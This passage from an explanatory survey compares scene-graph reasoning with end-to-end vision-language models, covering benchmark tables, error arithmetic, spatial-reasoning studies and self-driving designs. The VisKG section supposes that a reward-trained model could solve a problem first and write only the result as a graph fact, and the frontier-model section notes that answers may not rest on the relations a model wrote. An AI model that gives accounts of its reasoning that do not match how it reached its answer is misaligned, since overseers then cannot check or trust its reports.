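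Each reading also needs its own validation. The two stages that Lepori and colleagues found in CLIP were missing from a DINO model on the harder task, and the filters in CoReX's rules mattered for faces but not for teapots. A new version of a model may store the same relation elsewhere, so someone would have to repeat the tests after every update. Unlike a graph swap, these tests need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that offer VLMs only as an online service don't usually provide.

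Corrections are also less precise. Editing one triplet leaves the rest of the graph unchanged, whereas strengthening positions as Cui and colleagues did affects the whole image. Their method also lowered accuracy by up to five points on tests unrelated to position. Kang and colleagues could move a single object by altering its word, but in more than a third of cases this did not reverse the median model's answer.

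## What explicit relations cost and gain against end-to-end training

Unlike an end-to-end network, a system that decides from a graph shows all the relations it used, but researchers disagree about how much accuracy it loses by working this way. In tests from 2026, structured systems did best when the rule was known in advance and the images contained more objects than the training images. On open-ended questions about photographs, their accuracy improved less or fell.

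### Two opposing claims

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. With those two features, a model with three if-then rules predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the researchers find problems in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

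Rudin therefore considers banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which anyone deploying a black box must first prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

Rudin claims less for vision, where pixels aren't meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, but argues that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that compares parts of a bird photograph with stored parts of training photographs, then adds up the similarities to choose a species. It has no named relations. Her argument applies most directly to the step after the graph is built, where a readable rule may do as well as a network if the objects and relations are correct. It doesn't establish that a graph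 can hold everything useful in the pixels.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues instead that building in human knowledge helps at first but then holds progress back, while general methods keep improving as computing gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, researchers once designed programs to search for edges or simple solid shapes, but networks that learn their own features now perform much better. Sutton warns against building in simple ways of thinking about space and objects, and a scene graph with 50 fixed predicates is one of them.

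Sutton's argument is about performance, so it leaves open whether a small loss of accuracy is worth accepting for a system people can check. A graph also doesn't have to be designed entirely by hand. R1-SGG, for example, is a general VLM that learned to write graphs from data. Sutton's argument conflicts most with the case for scene graphs when the final decision may use only what the graph contains.

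### Details, vocabulary, labels and time

The relation "cup, left of, plate" is true whether the cup touches the plate or stands a metre away. *Scene Graph Thinking* provides some evidence of how much such details matter. The study used scene graphs to produce 120,000 training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM. It varied what the model wrote before its answer, then tested the model on CV-Bench, whose 2D part covers counting and spatial relations and whose 3D part covers depth and distance.

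| What the model learned to write | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Answer only | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Object descriptions, then answer | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Boxes, then answer | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Descriptions, boxes and depth, then answer | 75.5% | 69.7% |

Writing the objects' coordinates and depth helped, but describing the objects didn't. To decide whether a jar is left of a pitcher, the model outputs the horizontal spans of the jar (564 to 671) and the pitcher (770 to 908). *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) similarly concludes that reasoning in language works well once spatial structure is symbolic, but is much less reliable for continuous geometry. A graph can store coordinates too, but checking numbers takes a person longer than checking "left of".

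An open vocabulary can express relations that a fixed list of predicates leaves out, but it makes graphs harder to score. *Scene Graph Thinking* rewards its model for finding the right objects but not for individual relations, because several relations can be valid for the same pair of objects.

Explicit relations also require annotation, whereas an end-to-end model can learn from questions and answers alone. *Scene Graph Thinking* replaced human annotators with a 72-billion-parameter VLM, a depth estimator, a segmentation network and a 120-billion-parameter language model. This saves human work, but errors in the generated graphs can enter the training data unless a filter catches them.

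Writing a graph also takes time. In a test on video by Makarov and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini took 2.5 seconds per graph and Gemini-3-flash took 3.9 seconds. Their own model took 0.64 seconds on photographs. A car at 50 km/h travels about 54 metres in 3.9 seconds and about 9 metres in 0.64 seconds. Detectors that don't write text can be faster still.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an answer needs $n$ facts, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is $p^n$. With five facts that are each right 90% of the time, this is

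$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

For all five to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 98% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. A system that misses an object also misses all of its relations, so errors cluster in some images while others have none. The probability that all five facts are right can range from 50% to 90%, depending on how the errors overlap.

Rudin uses similar arithmetic to argue against complicated black boxes. If people entering the 130 factors for COMPAS make a mistake in 1% of them, more than half of the surveys contain at least one mistake (73% if the mistakes are independent). The same calculation applies to a readable rule that uses 130 edges of a graph.

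A wrong fact doesn't always make the answer wrong. Imagine a system that checks five doors and reports whether an odd number are open. Two mistakes cancel each other out, so with 90% accuracy per door the answer is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.1)^5\big) \approx 0.66$$

In about 7% of cases, the answer is right even though at least two of the facts used to reach it are wrong. If the question is whether any door is open and three of them are, a mistake about one door doesn't change the answer.

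An end-to-end network can misjudge the same doors, but it doesn't have to settle on "open" or "closed" before the final step, so later steps can take the uncertainty into account. Structured systems that calculate with probabilities can do this too.

### Known rules and larger scenes

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, measured both the accumulation of errors and the benefits of an explicit rule. They compared several systems on three tasks with artificial images:

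- add two handwritten numbers
- decide whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s
- decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour

Their own system, VLC, uses a VLM to list the digits or shapes. A program compiles the written rule into a logical circuit, which then computes the answer. The table compares VLC with the same VLM (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) answering directly, and with the visual programming system ViperGPT. "Small" test images have three digits or shapes, and "large" ones have seven. All fine-tuning used only small images.

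| System | Addition, small | Addition, large | Odd 1s, small | Odd 1s, large | Colours, small | Colours, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, direct | 27.0% | 1.9% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 65.1% | 66.6% |
| VLM, fine-tuned on answers | 79.7% | 1.4% | 99.8% | 52.0% | 100.0% | 57.8% |
| ViperGPT | 19.7% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 42.7% | 96.6% | 84.7% |
| VLC | 54.6% | 52.1% | 97.4% | 60.3% | 96.0% | 92.2% |
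| VLC, fine-tuned on recognition | 86.5% | 53.1% | 99.8% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 97.4% |

Fine-tuning on answers worked very well for small images, where it beat the basic version of VLC on all three tasks. On large images, it did no better than chance at telling whether the number of 1s was odd. The network had evidently learned something that worked for three digits but wasn't the rule. Fine-tuning the VLM to recognize digits and shapes carried over to large images much better, because the circuit already contained the rule and applied it to any number of objects.

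VLC is also more data-efficient, since it needs no examples to learn the rule. The comparison isn't quite equal, because VLC's recognition training uses a label for every object instead of one answer per image. VLC also receives the rule in a form that a program can execute, while the other systems get it in words. In CLOSURE, systems had to write their own programs for unfamiliar questions, and structured systems did not always succeed.

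VLC's errors are easy to locate because the circuit makes no mistakes, so every wrong answer starts with a recognition error. Prism, another system in the comparison, passes the VLM's list to a language model instead of a circuit. On addition, Prism's recognition was about as accurate as VLC's but its answers were worse, so the language model must have caused the difference. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the list of predicates in such designs as a checkpoint and says that different reasoning programs can use the same list.

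The recognition scores show how errors accumulate. They appear to count an image as correct only if the VLM recognizes everything in it. For rows of 0s and 1s, the score before fine-tuning was 97% with three digits and 49% with seven. The three-digit score suggests that each digit was right about 99% of the time, and at that rate all seven would be right in 93% of images. The longer rows therefore made each digit harder to recognize and also gave the VLM more chances to fail. In the colour task, the VLM recognized everything in only 62% of large images, yet VLC gave the right answer for 92%, because one wrong colour often doesn't change the answer.

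Larger VLMs were better at recognition, as Sutton would expect, but when they answered directly, they still scored about 50% on the odd-number task with five digits. The largest had 32 billion parameters, so this may not hold for current frontier models. VLC also needs a new circuit for each task, and someone has to supply the rule, which few questions about photographs include.

### Answering from a graph instead of the image

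For open questions, *Scene Graph Thinking* reports large gains over the same VLM without its structured training. On CV-Bench's questions about spatial relations, the 3-billion-parameter version rose from 72.6% to 89.9% and the 7-billion version from 84.9% to 93.2%. But an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 92.0%, almost matching the 7-billion version without the structured training.

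Much of the gain also comes from the new training data rather than the written reasoning. The smaller model's score on the whole 2D part rose by 10.8 points. Training on answers alone accounts for 5.8 of those points, the written descriptions and coordinates for 2.7, and a final stage of reinforcement learning for the rest. The model still has the image as input when it answers, so these results don't measure how well it could answer from the graph alone.

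*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a graph can replace the image when a VLM answers a question. Its method, VisKG, trains a VLM to write a short graph with only the facts needed for one question. The same VLM then answers from the graph and the question, without the image. Training rewards the VLM for getting this answer right and for keeping the graph short. The table compares these answers with answers given when the image was available. MMMU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, and MathVerse has mathematics problems with diagrams.

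| Model | MMMU-Pro, with image | MMMU-Pro, graph only | MathVerse, with image | MathVerse, graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 34.2% | 24.5% | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 40.1% | 38.7% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 35.1% | 29.7% | 49.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 41.7% | 39.1% | 54.8% | 53.7% |

Training almost closed the gap. On a third benchmark, the cognition part of MME, the trained Qwen3-VL-8B even scored higher from the graph alone (684.7 out of 800) than with the image (668.7). But in both conditions the model wrote a description and a graph before answering, so neither score shows how well it would have done by answering directly.

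The good results from graphs alone may not mean that the graphs contain evidence a person can check. The VLM receives the question before it writes the graph, and it is rewarded if the graph leads to the right answer. It could therefore solve a geometry problem first and write only the result as a triplet, such as "angle B, equals, 40 degrees". The answer would depend on that triplet, but a reader couldn't see which angles the result came from.

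These graphs are also poor records of a scene, since the trained Qwen3-VL-8B's graphs of the same image for two different questions shared only 29% of their triplets on average. The graph format made little difference to accuracy. When short captions replaced graphs throughout training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 39.4% on MMMU-Pro from captions, compared with 39.1% from graphs. The graphs were on average 16% shorter than the captions.

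Graphs also tend to suit these questions better than they suit ordinary scenes. When Pandey and colleagues added scene graphs to real video of rooms, the VLM's answers got worse.

### Current VLMs on spatial questions

Even small open VLMs now do well on simple questions about two objects. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested 15 open VLMs and six frontier models on questions about depth and position. On the main set of 2,850 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91.1% when it had to answer at once and 87.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning significantly lowered the scores of six of the eight open models tested on this set and raised the score of one.

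*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found a similar decline in many models across 13 datasets, but the effect can be small or absent. Vision-R1, a model trained to reason about images, scored 58.9% with written reasoning and 59.6% without it. Written reasoning raised the score of a similar model, Vision-G1, by 0.4 points.

Zhang traced much of the harm to the relations that the models wrote. In one test, he used photographs with questions about left and right, and mirrored them so that the correct answer changed. If $a$ is the right answer for the original image $v$, the effect of the image is

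$$E = \Pr(\text{answer} = a \mid v) - \Pr(\text{answer} = a \mid \text{mirror}(v))$$

A model that always follows the image scores 100 points, and one that ignores it scores 0. Seven open models averaged 69.6 points when they answered directly, but 3.4 when Zhang gave them the reasoning they had written for the original image, with its conclusion removed. The models corrected none of the 125 false relations in that reasoning after another look at the image.

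Zhang also examined 3,014 cases in which open models were right when they answered directly and wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last relation the model wrote was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. Some models had the correct information internally, since a probe could still decode which object was in front while the model wrote that the other one was.

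A readable system is supposed to depend on what it writes. This makes each false relation more harmful, but it also makes corrections effective. When Zhang replaced a model's first spatial claim with a true one and let the model continue, five of six models were 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly.

Frontier models didn't lose accuracy by writing relations down. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the image when Zhang swapped it for one that contradicted their own text. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed the text, as the open models did, but Zhang ran these three with their reasoning mode off, so the difference may come from the setting rather than the models. Rechecking the image makes Claude, GPT and Gemini more reliable, but their answers may not be based on the relations they wrote.

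Questions with several steps are harder. *MultihopSpatial* (March 2026) tested 37 models on questions that combine several spatial conditions, and also checked whether they could locate the right object. On average, 59% of the correct answers came without a correct location, so a high score on spatial questions isn't enough to show that a model found the objects it was asked about. The test doesn't cover the newest frontier models.

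### Driving

Self-driving systems follow three main designs, which differ in how they use explicit relations. In a modular system, one part detects road users and lanes, and a separate planner computes a path from that list. An end-to-end network maps camera images directly to steering and speed, or to a planned path. A third design trains all the parts together but keeps readable intermediate outputs.

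UniAD, a research system from 2023, is a well-known early example of the third design. It tracks road users, maps the lanes, predicts where everyone will move and then plans a path. Its parts pass feature vectors to each other, so training on the final path can also improve the earlier steps. But the planner also receives information that the readable outputs don't show.

A list of objects, lanes and relations lets engineers investigate a failure. If a car didn't brake for a cyclist, they can check whether the cyclist was on the list and in the right lane. If not, perception failed; otherwise, the error came later, in predicting the cyclist's movement or planning the path. In a modular system, they can also correct the entry and rerun the planner on the recorded drive.

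They can check rules as well. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology, has published a set of safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rule assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, and $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car must then stay at least 23 metres behind.

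A program can apply this rule to every moment of a recorded drive, but it needs distances and speeds, which a bare triplet such as "car, behind, car" doesn't contain. It also needs an accurate list. If perception missed the front car, or a reasoning shortcut gave it the wrong label, the program can't find the violation.

When the planner also uses unnamed features, the list no longer covers everything that influences the car. This can be an advantage, because the network may learn to slow down when a ball rolls out between parked cars even if the list has no category for balls. But it may also learn to brake for certain shadows, and engineers who checked the list would find no object that explains the braking. In a system like UniAD, deleting a pedestrian from the list may not change the path, because the planner can still detect the pedestrian from the features. Engineers can use the list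 to reject a path that would hit a listed object, but they can't assume the list explains why the network produced a path.

The companies disagree about which design is best, and each has a commercial interest in its own. Tesla, which sells driving software with its cars, has said since 2024 that a single end-to-end network handles its city driving. Wayve, which supplies driving software to carmakers, also promotes end-to-end learning. Mobileye argues for separate components that engineers can verify. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, published a research model called EMMA in 2024. EMMA is close to the third design because it produces planned paths, detected objects and road layouts from camera images.

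Crash rates from these companies' cars can't settle the dispute, even when independent researchers calculate them, because the cars also differ in their sensors, maps and roads, and in whether a human driver supervises them. A fair test would keep these factors the same and change only the planner's input.
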